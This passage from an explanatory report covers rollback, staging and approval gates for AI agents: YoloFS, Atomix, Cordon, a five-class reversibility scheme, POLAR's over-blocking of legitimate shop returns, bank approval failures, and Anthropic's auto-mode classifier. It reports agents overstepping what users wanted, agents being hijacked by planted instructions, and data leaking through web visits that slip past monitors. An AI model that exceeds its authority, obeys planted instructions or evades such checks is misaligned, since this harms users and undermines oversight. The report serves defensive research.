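Zhong and colleagues first wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary command does hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors deletes source files. In some tasks the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script, and in others the command was a compiled program with no source code to read. The researchers did not tell the agents to look out for damage.

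Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it took the program apart and asked the user before running it. OpenAI's Codex asked for permission every time, but its requests showed only the command, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight of the eleven tasks. In the other three it accepted the harmful changes, but they stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. In one of these tasks, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code saw the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. In another, an installer overwrote the project's settings, and Claude Code judged the new ones safe.

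The agent therefore caught changes that made no sense for the task and missed the plausible ones. Human reviewers might well miss them too, but none took part in the test. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which kept the lists of changes short. In a separate speed test, a session of work on the Linux operating system ended with a commit of more than 100,000 files, far more than anyone could check one by one.

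The second test measured how often YoloFS interrupts the user. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Software answered "allow" to every request.

| Agent | Tasks completed correctly | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
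| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission requests because it asked only about files outside the project folder. But Zhong and colleagues did not count the final review. A user who reviewed and committed after each of these one-step tasks would have acted 1.4 times per task, more often than with Claude Code alone. YoloFS saves user actions in long sessions, where one review can cover dozens of commands.

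### A travel booking that falls through

Outside the file system, an agent deals with companies that will not let its owner stage changes to their records. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines staging with compensation. The software groups related effects into one transaction and handles each effect according to whether it is reversible.

Atomix can hold changes to local files and data until the transaction commits. It lets reservations go ahead at once, because the agent needs the confirmations, and keeps a compensating action ready for each. It holds emails, transfers and other irreversible actions until the whole transaction commits. The developer who connects a tool to Atomix writes a short piece of code, called an adapter, that specifies which of these treatments the tool's actions need.

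Suppose the firm's agent books a trip for an employee who is visiting a client. She needs a flight, a hotel and a hire car, and the client should get an email with her arrival time.

| Step | What happens straight away | What Atomix does if the trip falls through |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a $420 seat until tomorrow evening | The airline reserves the seat without charging for it | Releases the seat |
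| Book a hotel room for $300 | The hotel charges the firm's card | Cancels the room and gets $260 back |
| Email the client | Atomix puts the email in a queue | Deletes the email |
| Reserve a hire car | The hire company has no cars left | Nothing, because there is no reservation to cancel |

After the third step, Atomix reports the email to the agent as queued, so the agent does not act as if the client had read it. When the car reservation fails, Atomix aborts the transaction. It deletes the email, so the client never hears about the trip, and runs the compensating actions in reverse order, first for the hotel and then for the seat. The firm loses the hotel's $40 cancellation fee, which Atomix reports as an unresolved cost.

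If the agent had relied on compensation alone, the email would have gone out at the third step, and the agent could only have followed it with an apology. Staging alone would have avoided the card charge but left the agent without a hotel confirmation to work with. The seat needed neither method because the airline offers a reversible purchase with a deadline.

If a car had been available, Atomix would have committed the transaction by accepting the hotel booking as final, paying for the seat and sending the email. The payment and the email are irreversible, and Atomix has to carry them out one after the other. If the payment goes through and the mail server then fails permanently, the transaction is only partly committed. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software in Atomix's position can prevent this, because the airline and the mail server would have to coordinate their actions. Atomix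 retries a limited number of times, then stops and reports which actions it completed.

### When Atomix commits

A transaction may also have to wait for other agents. Atomix gives each transaction a number that fixes its place in the order. For each resource, such as a hotel booking, it keeps a marker called a frontier, which reaches the number *e* only when every transaction numbered below *e* that touches the resource has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) can commit when

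frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

Suppose transaction 7 is moving a hotel booking from Tuesday to Wednesday. Transaction 8, run by a colleague's agent, has read the old date and queued an email telling the client to expect a visitor on Tuesday. The frontier for the booking stays at 7 until transaction 7 has finished, so the email waits. Once transaction 7 commits, Atomix detects that transaction 8 used the old date and aborts it, and the colleague's agent plans again with the new date.

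This only works if the list of resources is complete. Before a transaction can commit, the program that runs the agents must seal it by declaring that the transaction will read and change nothing more. If another effect appears after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.

### Tests of Atomix

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether emails from failed transactions would still be sent. They ran a workflow 100 times for each of five problems that required cancelling it, such as a tool failure or an outdated reading. A correct system would have sent none of the 500 emails.

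| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid transactions. Atomix's zero is expected, since it holds every email until the transaction commits. Two older transaction methods also scored zero, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, against 17 for Atomix. In the last row, one wrong label removed most of the protection, so someone has to classify every tool correctly.

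The checkpoint method failed because it restored the agent and then repeated the call, which sent the email again. The checkpoint method did much better in a test of recovery from faults, in which researchers gave each tool call a 30 per cent chance of failing across 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Atomix completed 17 tasks with no leftover effects, and the checkpoint method completed 16. None of the six other methods completed more than two. Firms whose agents rarely do anything irreversible may therefore gain little from using Atomix instead of ordinary checkpoints.

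Atomix had a clearer advantage in a test where four agents made conflicting changes to the same order. Locking the order only during each call let through an average of 4.9 conflicting changes per run, while Atomix let none through. Locking the order for the whole workflow was just as safe, but it made agents wait.

### Checking the whole task with Cordon

Atomix does not check the contents of emails. If every booking succeeds, it will send the email to the client even if the agent has pasted the employee's passport number into it. To prevent this, the firm would have to add its own check before the commit. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such a check.

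They give the example of an agent that investigates a computer outage. It reads log files, one of which contains a password for another program. It then summarises the logs, writes a note on how to fix the fault and drafts a chat message for the staff on duty. A reviewer who looked at each step separately would approve them all, but the agent may have copied the password from the log into the summary and from there into the message.

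Cordon stages file changes in what Chen and colleagues call shadow state, and puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so a chat message that draws on a log file stays linked to that file even if the agent has reworded the contents along the way. By contrast, a filter that searches outgoing messages for passwords can miss one that the agent has encoded or split up.

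When the task is finished, Cordon checks it as a whole. Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction T as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

C stands for what the user currently wants, what the agent is authorised to do, and the system's rules. E is the set of outside effects, and W and D are the files written and deleted. A transaction can commit only if it complies with C, all its outside effects are still waiting, and Cordon can still reverse its file changes. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination, so the chat message stays in the outbox. Cordon can then abort the task or ask a person to approve only this message to this channel.

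A computer can also crash after sending something but before recording that it did. Cordon gives each outside action an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. After a restart, Cordon resends an action that had left the outbox only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through. Otherwise it leaves the case for a person. This means the caterer's invoice is more likely to be paid late than paid twice.

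### Tests of Cordon

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. They ran the workflows with no protection, with the existing defences, and with Cordon.

| Protection | Stopped before commit | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command added a line to a file that controls remote logins. In another, a clean-up command deleted many files, all in a folder the agent had permission to change. Both looked acceptable before they ran, but Cordon stopped them because it could check the staged results.

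Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the same kinds of risk that Cordon's rules describe, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended. It is much weaker evidence of how Cordon handles a risk that no rule covers. For example, a payment of $48,000 to the right caterer involves no secret and no mass deletion, so Cordon would stop it only if the firm had set a limit on amounts.

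The researchers tested undo separately, in 15 trials of five scripted failures. Cordon removed every trace of the failed step in a typical run, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command typically left 73 differences behind, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough clean-up with Git worked in 12 trials but could not restore changed file permissions.

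When a person approved everything, Cordon raised the average time for the risky workflows from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. When Cordon rejected risky transactions outright, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many runs ended early. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon's guarantees hold only for tools that it can observe. It has to block a plugin whose effects are hidden, or merely record that the plugin ran.

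Staging can also improve an agent's work. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, built a data analysis agent that explores the data, runs code and checks the result in short cycles. If a check fails, the agent discards the cycle's files and removes the attempt from its memory, then tries again with a note on what went wrong. The agent scored 10.6 per cent higher than the best existing agents, including Claude Code. Discarding both keeps the agent's memory consistent with its files, which avoids the mismatch that hurt agents in the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues.

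### Undo in cloud repairs and long plans

Agents that repair online services need undo because a wrong fix can take a slow website offline. STRATUS, a system from 2025, divides the work among agents that detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it. It treats each fix as a transaction and, if the fix fails, returns the service to a safe state before continuing. According to the survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems.

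That comparison covers whole systems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from undo. Undo probably explains at least part of it, because an agent that can safely try a second fix should succeed more often than one that gets a single attempt. But returning a live shop's website to its earlier settings would not bring back the customers who gave up while the wrong fix was running.

*SagaLLM* (2025) adapts Garcia-Molina and Salem's method to plans that several agents carry out together. It mainly adds a graph of dependencies, in which each link (oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ) records that operation oⱼ depends on operation oᵢ under the condition cᵢⱼ. In the travel booking, the hotel room depends on the flight landing on Tuesday. If the airline moves the flight to Wednesday, the system can work out that it has to cancel the room. It can leave alone a restaurant booking for the following week, because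 no link connects that booking to the flight.

SagaLLM also stores the details needed for compensation outside the agents' conversations, because language models tend to lose such details over a long task. An agent without the hotel's booking number cannot cancel the room. A separate check confirms that the stored record is complete enough to use. As *Always-On Agents* points out, the method still assumes that a compensating action exists and that the system can reconstruct the earlier state. An email to the client meets neither condition, so SagaLLM would need something like Atomix's queue to handle it.

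### How rare rollback is

These systems are exceptions. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works and reports a rollback mechanism in 27 of them (about 6 per cent), while 269 deal with retrieving stored information.

The figure of 27 is an estimate. A second person independently classified part of the collection, and the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The count includes every kind of rollback, from restoring a stored fact to reversing a payment, and it covers mostly research papers, so commercial products may differ. Even if the true number were three times as high, more than four in five of the works would have no way to undo anything. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds after an agent's stored information has been corrupted, or how much it costs.

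## The case for gating only what cannot be undone

Few systems can undo what an agent has done, and people have limited time to approve actions in advance. A natural response is to let the agent take reversible actions without asking, have the system stage whatever can wait, and have a person concentrate on the rest. *When Agents Act Unwatched* describes a sliding scale on which harder-to-repair actions deserve more evidence and more independent review beforehand.

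Suppose the firm's agent makes 400 tool calls a day, of which 310 read something, 60 edit the firm's own files, 20 send emails and 10 make payments. The bookkeeper can spend 30 minutes a day on reviews. If she reviews all 90 calls that change something, she has 20 seconds for each. If she skips the file edits, because the firm keeps earlier copies, she has a minute for each email and payment, which is long enough to open an invoice and compare the amounts.

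Concentrating on irreversible actions also makes the gate less likely to miss exactly those mistakes that the undo cannot repair.

Singapore's IMDA, which recommends human approval for irreversible actions, describes Dayos, a company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes. Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how well the sorting works.

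### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi give the most detailed scheme for this kind of sorting. The table shows an example of each class from their tool registry, with the rule they suggest.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Viewing the changes selected for a project's next version | Act without asking |
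| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen | Saving a new version of the project in Git | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the list of changes selected for the next version | Ask each time |
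| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Changing database records with a command that takes effect at once | Never act without explicit approval |

R3 also covers changes to passwords, access rights and the availability of a service, even when someone could reverse them quickly. R4 covers any message meant for an outsider, so the firm would have to approve the caterer's receipt as well as an email with the payroll attached.

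By these definitions, the same payment tool can produce actions in several classes. The caterer's payment is R1 while it is scheduled and probably R3 once the money has gone. A completed payment to a forger is R4 in practice. The three tool calls may differ only in a date or an account number.

### Why the tool's name is not enough

Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore checks a call's arguments, the details the agent fills in. Each tool has a base class that reflects the most serious thing it can do. Rules can then lower the class for particular arguments, such as one file-editing tool's preview option, which displays an edit without making it. If no rule matches, the base class applies. The software treats unknown tools as R4.

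These rules are easy to get wrong. A database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. An AI assistant helping to review the registry proposed R0 for a browser search tool and overlooked an option that saves the results to a file.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the setting. A firm can lower a private file edit to R1 by saving a copy first, but the software must receive confirmation that the copy was saved before the edit goes ahead. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

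An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but the address an agent requests can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" therefore treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the user has approved the destination.

*Revisable by Design* proposes a simpler measure, a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 for a whole task. It treats the ratio as fixed by the agent's tools and known before the task begins. If the same payment tool makes both cancellable and final payments, the ratio can only be a rough guide.

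### How 536 tools sort

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called MCP. They put 333 tools that change nothing in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 irreversible tools in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are thus irreversible. By default, their software prompts the user for any tool in R2 or above, so only 31 of those 203 tools, or 15 per cent, would run without a prompt.

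These figures make it unlikely that most changes can go ahead unreviewed. But they count tools, not how often each is used, and an agent may mostly use a few restorable ones. Argument rules and saved copies also move some calls into lower classes.

A firm that relied on the safety labels that come with its tools would class some of them differently from Waghmare and Sufi. MCP lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes and compared the results for 481 tools. The labels gave a different class for 118 tools, about a quarter, which was higher for 85 and lower for 33. None of the labels could produce R2, because MCP has no way to record that a further action would offset the first.

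For 61 tools, the differences would have changed whether the software prompted the user. It would have prompted for 41 of them only under the labels, and for the other 20 only under the registry. Those 20 include ten tools labelled read-only that the registry classes as irreversible.

*L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents. The software computes each tool's tier from the least reversible kind of effect the tool can have, and treats a tool with no listed effects as irreversible. This avoids relying on the maker to label the tier, though somebody still has to list the effects correctly.

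### One reviewer's second look

The registry is a draft that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His rating matched the registry's for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, the class whose actions can go ahead with a notice afterwards. Sufi moved all but one of them to higher classes.

This was a weak test of the registry. Sufi co-wrote the registry, and he made 139 of his ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, which can cause the same approval fatigue as any other long list of requests. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy.

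One reason reviewers disagree is that they treat incidental notifications differently. When an agent edits a shared document, for example, the program may automatically email everyone who follows it. The registry's convention is to judge the edit and ignore the emails, while a stricter reviewer would count the emails as something outsiders have seen. Reviewers can also disagree about who can carry out the recovery. So two firms could adopt the same five classes and still sort the same tools differently.

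### Does sorting reduce the number of prompts?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their gate to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The runs came from AgentDojo, a set of tests that includes attacks through planted instructions, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Of the runs, 1,209 were harmless and 949 contained an attack. The researchers went through the recorded tool calls, without running the agent again, and counted where each rule would have triggered a question to the user.

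The attack succeeded in 47 runs. The researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29 of these, so they used those to compare the rules.

| When the software asks the user | Prompts in harmless runs | Attack actions it would have asked about, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| For high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| For every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| For R2 to R4, with the session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
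| The same, but with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |
| For R2 to R4, with every web visit treated as R4 | 1,911 | 29 |

The full gate would have prompted the user about all 29 attack actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak, and the figure fell back to 18 when web visits were counted as ordinary reads. Treating every web visit as irreversible also covered all 29, with only seven more prompts than the session guard. The experiment supports asking before an agent visits an unfamiliar website, but it provides little evidence that sorting actions into five classes works better than sorting them into two.

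The results also don't suggest that the full gate would reduce prompts. It would have interrupted the harmless runs nine more times than the simple rule, though the two gave the same number of prompts in 1,196 of the 1,209 runs. Customer service tests account for 1,819 of the full gate's 1,904 prompts, and both rules gave identical totals for airlines, shops and telecoms. Nearly every change in these tests fell into R2 or above, where the full gate prompts anyway. Saving copies of private files would have removed only one prompt from the harmless runs.

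Asking only about high-severity actions would have cut the prompts by 43 per cent but covered only nine of the 29 attack actions. A budget for R2 actions might be a better compromise. For instance, a user could let the agent spend up to $50 a day on cancellation fees without asking. Waghmare and Sufi suggest such budgets but did not include one in this test.

The result might be different for a coding agent. In the YoloFS tests, staging halved Claude Code's permission requests because most of the work was in files that the system could restore. Sorting actions by whether they can be undone removes fewer requests when little of an agent's work can be undone, as with a customer service agent.

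### Finding the undo before approving the action

Waghmare and Sufi's classes do not set out the steps of the undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have the software work out those steps before it lets the agent act. Their program consults a hand-written list of which tools reverse which others, checks it against the current records, and assembles a sequence of undo steps. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the weakest step sets the score for the whole sequence:

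score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A step that reverses an action exactly scores its full weight *w*, which the list's author assigns and is often 1. A step that only compensates for the action scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss represents costs such as a cancellation fee. If *w* is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10, the step scores 0.855. Anything sent to an outsider scores zero. POLAR blocks an action if it finds no complete sequence of such steps or if the score is below 0.80, so it would allow a booking change that scores 0.855 but block the same change combined with an email to the customer.

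Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on the three kinds of customer service in τ²-bench. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. The table shows scores out of 1 for four of the models.

| Model | Airline, without and with POLAR | Shop, without and with POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 |
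| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 |

POLAR helped the weaker models on the airline tasks and hurt the stronger ones, probably because a weak agent makes many wrong changes, so blocking its changes does more good than harm. The search for an undo may have contributed nothing to the weaker models' gains. Kang and colleagues also tried a version of POLAR that recognised only exact reversals. The airline system has none, so this version refused almost every change, yet it raised Qwen3 8B's score by 0.09, compared with 0.08 for full POLAR in the same set of tests.

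In the shop tests, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. Customers often have good reason to ask for these, and a shop that refuses them because they are hard to reverse is failing at its job. Under the combined view, the software would ask a person in such cases instead of refusing. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks for consent, but they could not verify its results.

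### Checking everything and keeping undo in reserve

*Parallax* requires checks even for reversible actions. Every proposed action goes first to a set of fixed rules, which settle most cases at once. Unclear cases go on to automatic classifiers, then to a second AI model, and finally to a person. The system also saves copies before destructive changes, for use as a last resort, and keeps up to 100 of them for up to 30 days.

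In a test with 280 harmful and 50 legitimate actions, the checks blocked 277 of the harmful actions and none of the legitimate ones. A stricter setting blocked all 280 harmful actions, but also 18 legitimate ones. These scores are somewhat inflated because the system's developer had added rules after earlier tests exposed gaps. The evaluation covered only the checks, not restoration.

The three harmful actions that got through were the deletion of a temporary file, a message to an outside web service, and a command that lists a computer's settings, which can include passwords. A saved copy could restore the file, but it could not take back anything sent to the web service or make an exposed password secret again. Undo would therefore have helped with one of the three, though this is a very small sample.

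Only one of the 280 actions reached the stage where a person decides. In most stages, automatic checks take about two seconds, so a firm can run them on reversible actions too. Sorting actions by reversibility is mainly useful for saving the reviewer's time, which is scarcer.

### Harm before the reversal

A fully reversible action may still do serious damage before it is reversed. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes an agent that investigates suspicious logins on a company's network and recommends countermeasures. The agent may take only reversible measures on its own, such as quarantining an email inbox. A human must approve irreversible ones, and the agent must supply a script for undoing each action it proposes.

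The system is also meant to test each measure on a simulated copy of the network. Otherwise, the agent might quarantine the company's only DNS server, which looks up the addresses of other machines. An administrator could reconnect the server in a minute, but until then much of the network would stop working. Vallabhaneni and colleagues put disconnecting a machine in the tier that needs human approval, evidently because it can be disruptive, even though it is easy to reverse.

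It is unclear how far they trust reversibility, because elsewhere they require human approval for every change to the network. They also did not test the undo scripts. In their detection tests, about 9 per cent of the agent's alarms were false. If the agent quarantined an inbox after each of 100 alarms, around nine innocent employees would lose access to their email until somebody noticed.

A firm can include this kind of harm in its decision. Let *p* be the chance that an action is a mistake, *D* the damage per hour while the mistake stands, *t* the hours until someone reverses it, and *L* the loss that remains afterwards. The expected loss from letting the action run is

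p × (D × t + L)

Suppose a firm's agent can switch off its online ordering page, which brings in $2,000 of sales an hour. One click restores the page, but nobody notices a mistaken switch-off for three hours. If 1 per cent of switch-offs are mistakes, the expected loss from each is 0.01 × $6,000, or $60. The agent can also buy $30 of stationery that the shop will not take back. At the same error rate, the expected loss is 30 cents. If a review costs $1 and reliably catches the mistake, the firm should review the switch-off and let the stationery order go through. A rule based only on reversibility would review the stationery order and let the switch-off go through.

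Waghmare and Sufi accept that an action may cause serious harm before anyone can compensate for it, and say their classes do not replace limits based on severity. IMDA likewise lists high-stakes and irreversible actions separately when it recommends human approval.

Undoing an action can also cause harm. According to *Always-On Agents*, restoring an agent to an earlier state can bring back a permission that someone has since revoked. A firm that lets an agent undo its own actions without approval would need to check the undo as well.

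These judgements determine whether a person must approve a password reset. Dayos treats resets as low in severity and fully reversible, so its agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts credential changes in R3 and would require a person's approval each time. If a thief posing as an employee obtains a new password, the company can reset it again after the audit, but the thief may already have read the employee's email.

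## How well do checks before the action catch mistakes?

Most of the schemes described so far send an agent's riskiest actions to a person, which only helps if that person spots the bad ones. In two errors at Citibank, several people in a row approved the wrong payment. Researchers have also started to plant bad requests among an agent's ordinary ones and count how many get through.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

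Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. By mistake, it also sent them $894 million of its own money, repaying the whole loan three years early. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), an opinion from the Second Circuit federal appeals court, explains how this happened.

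A few lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one. The easiest way to process this in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off and direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so it never left the bank. By default, Flexcube sent every payment out by wire. To override this, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number beside each. The employee who set up the payment ticked only PRINCIPAL.

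Citibank required three people to approve a payment like this, a procedure it called "six-eye" review. A second employee checked the entry. A senior manager then gave final approval by email: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three believed the PRINCIPAL box was enough, although the bank's manual also listed two other boxes. When the second employee released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank". He expected the interest to leave the bank, and the warning didn't show an amount, so he clicked "yes".

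A fourth approver with the same belief would probably have approved the payment too. The warning did not help because it would also have appeared if the staff had ticked the right boxes. A screen that showed the outgoing total of $902 million beside the intended $7.8 million would have made the discrepancy visible to the approvers.

The second employee found the error the next morning while comparing the bank's records, and Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon. Investment managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused. The loan had been trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so their clients had received several times its market price.

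In 2021 a trial court let the managers keep the money. Recipients normally have to return a mistaken payment, but New York law makes an exception for a creditor who received what it was owed, did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. The Second Circuit overturned the ruling in September 2022 because the managers had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due.

By December 2022, Citibank had settled with all ten managers and recovered about three quarters of the mistaken payments, according to Insurance Journal (2022). American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory* reports that the ten had agreed to return the rest, and that the judge gave both sides 60 days to reopen the case if the settlement fell through. Reversing the payment took more than two years and two court rulings, although three people had approved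 it in under an hour.

### An $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 the same bank credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025) traces the error to four small payments to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. A sanctions filter had stopped the payments, and they remained stuck after the bank cleared them. The bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete.

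According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a second official checked the entry and also missed the error. Ninety minutes after the bank posted the credit, a third employee noticed a problem with its account balances. The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

It could do so because the money had only moved between two of Citi's own ledger accounts. In a statement quoted by Arise News (2025), the bank said its controls would also have stopped any funds from leaving. That is Citi's own assessment, and nothing that day tested those controls.

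A simple limit on amounts would have blocked a credit of $81 trillion. It might not have blocked the Revlon payment, because a bank that administers large loans sometimes has to pass on hundreds of millions of dollars. The Revlon error was also harder to see, since each lender received exactly what it was owed.

Neither case shows how often a second approver fails, because errors that approvers catch rarely make the news. To measure the failure rate, researchers have to plant errors and count the ones that people catch.

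### One dangerous command among dozens

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest such test for AI agents, in which users approved 97 per cent of the programming agent's permission prompts. This figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent if only one request in 50 were bad.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier, the second AI model that reviews actions in auto mode.

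The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89 per cent. The table, calculated from Anthropic's totals, shows how often the two agreed.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both auto mode and the tester, they would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. With a count as small as six, the gap may be partly due to chance, but the testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven, so they couldn't have added much either way.

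The testers also became less attentive as they worked. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands out of six. Many of them may never have read the prompts closely.

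The test may understate how well people catch bad commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if they approved a bad command. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer can catch more bad commands by refusing more commands overall.

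Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more sets of code changes. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for small flaws in the design to explain, but an independent replication would still be valuable.

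Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This points the same way but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

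Some users have stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts. Without an automatic gate, these users would realistically have no check on commands before they run.

### What the classifier misses

Auto mode did worse on a harder test when Anthropic introduced it earlier in 2026. The company tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. It also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

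The 17 per cent figure corresponds to about nine of the 52 real actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. The two figures don't show whether auto mode improved by August, because the tests measured different things. The commands shown to the testers were clearly dangerous, while whether the real actions were acceptable often depended on what the user had meant. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

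The set of 52 also included actions that employees had refused, so people had caught some of the mistakes that the classifier missed. Anthropic said at the time that someone who reviewed every action carefully would probably be worse off with auto mode. Anthropic's later experiment suggests that few people review that carefully.

Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, found further gaps by spending two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that the changes were not just tailored to known attacks.

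Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with planted instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the gate works, since only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, where an automatic reviewer cut the success rate of attacks from 19 to 5.8 per cent, stopping about seven in ten of those that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version of this reviewer.

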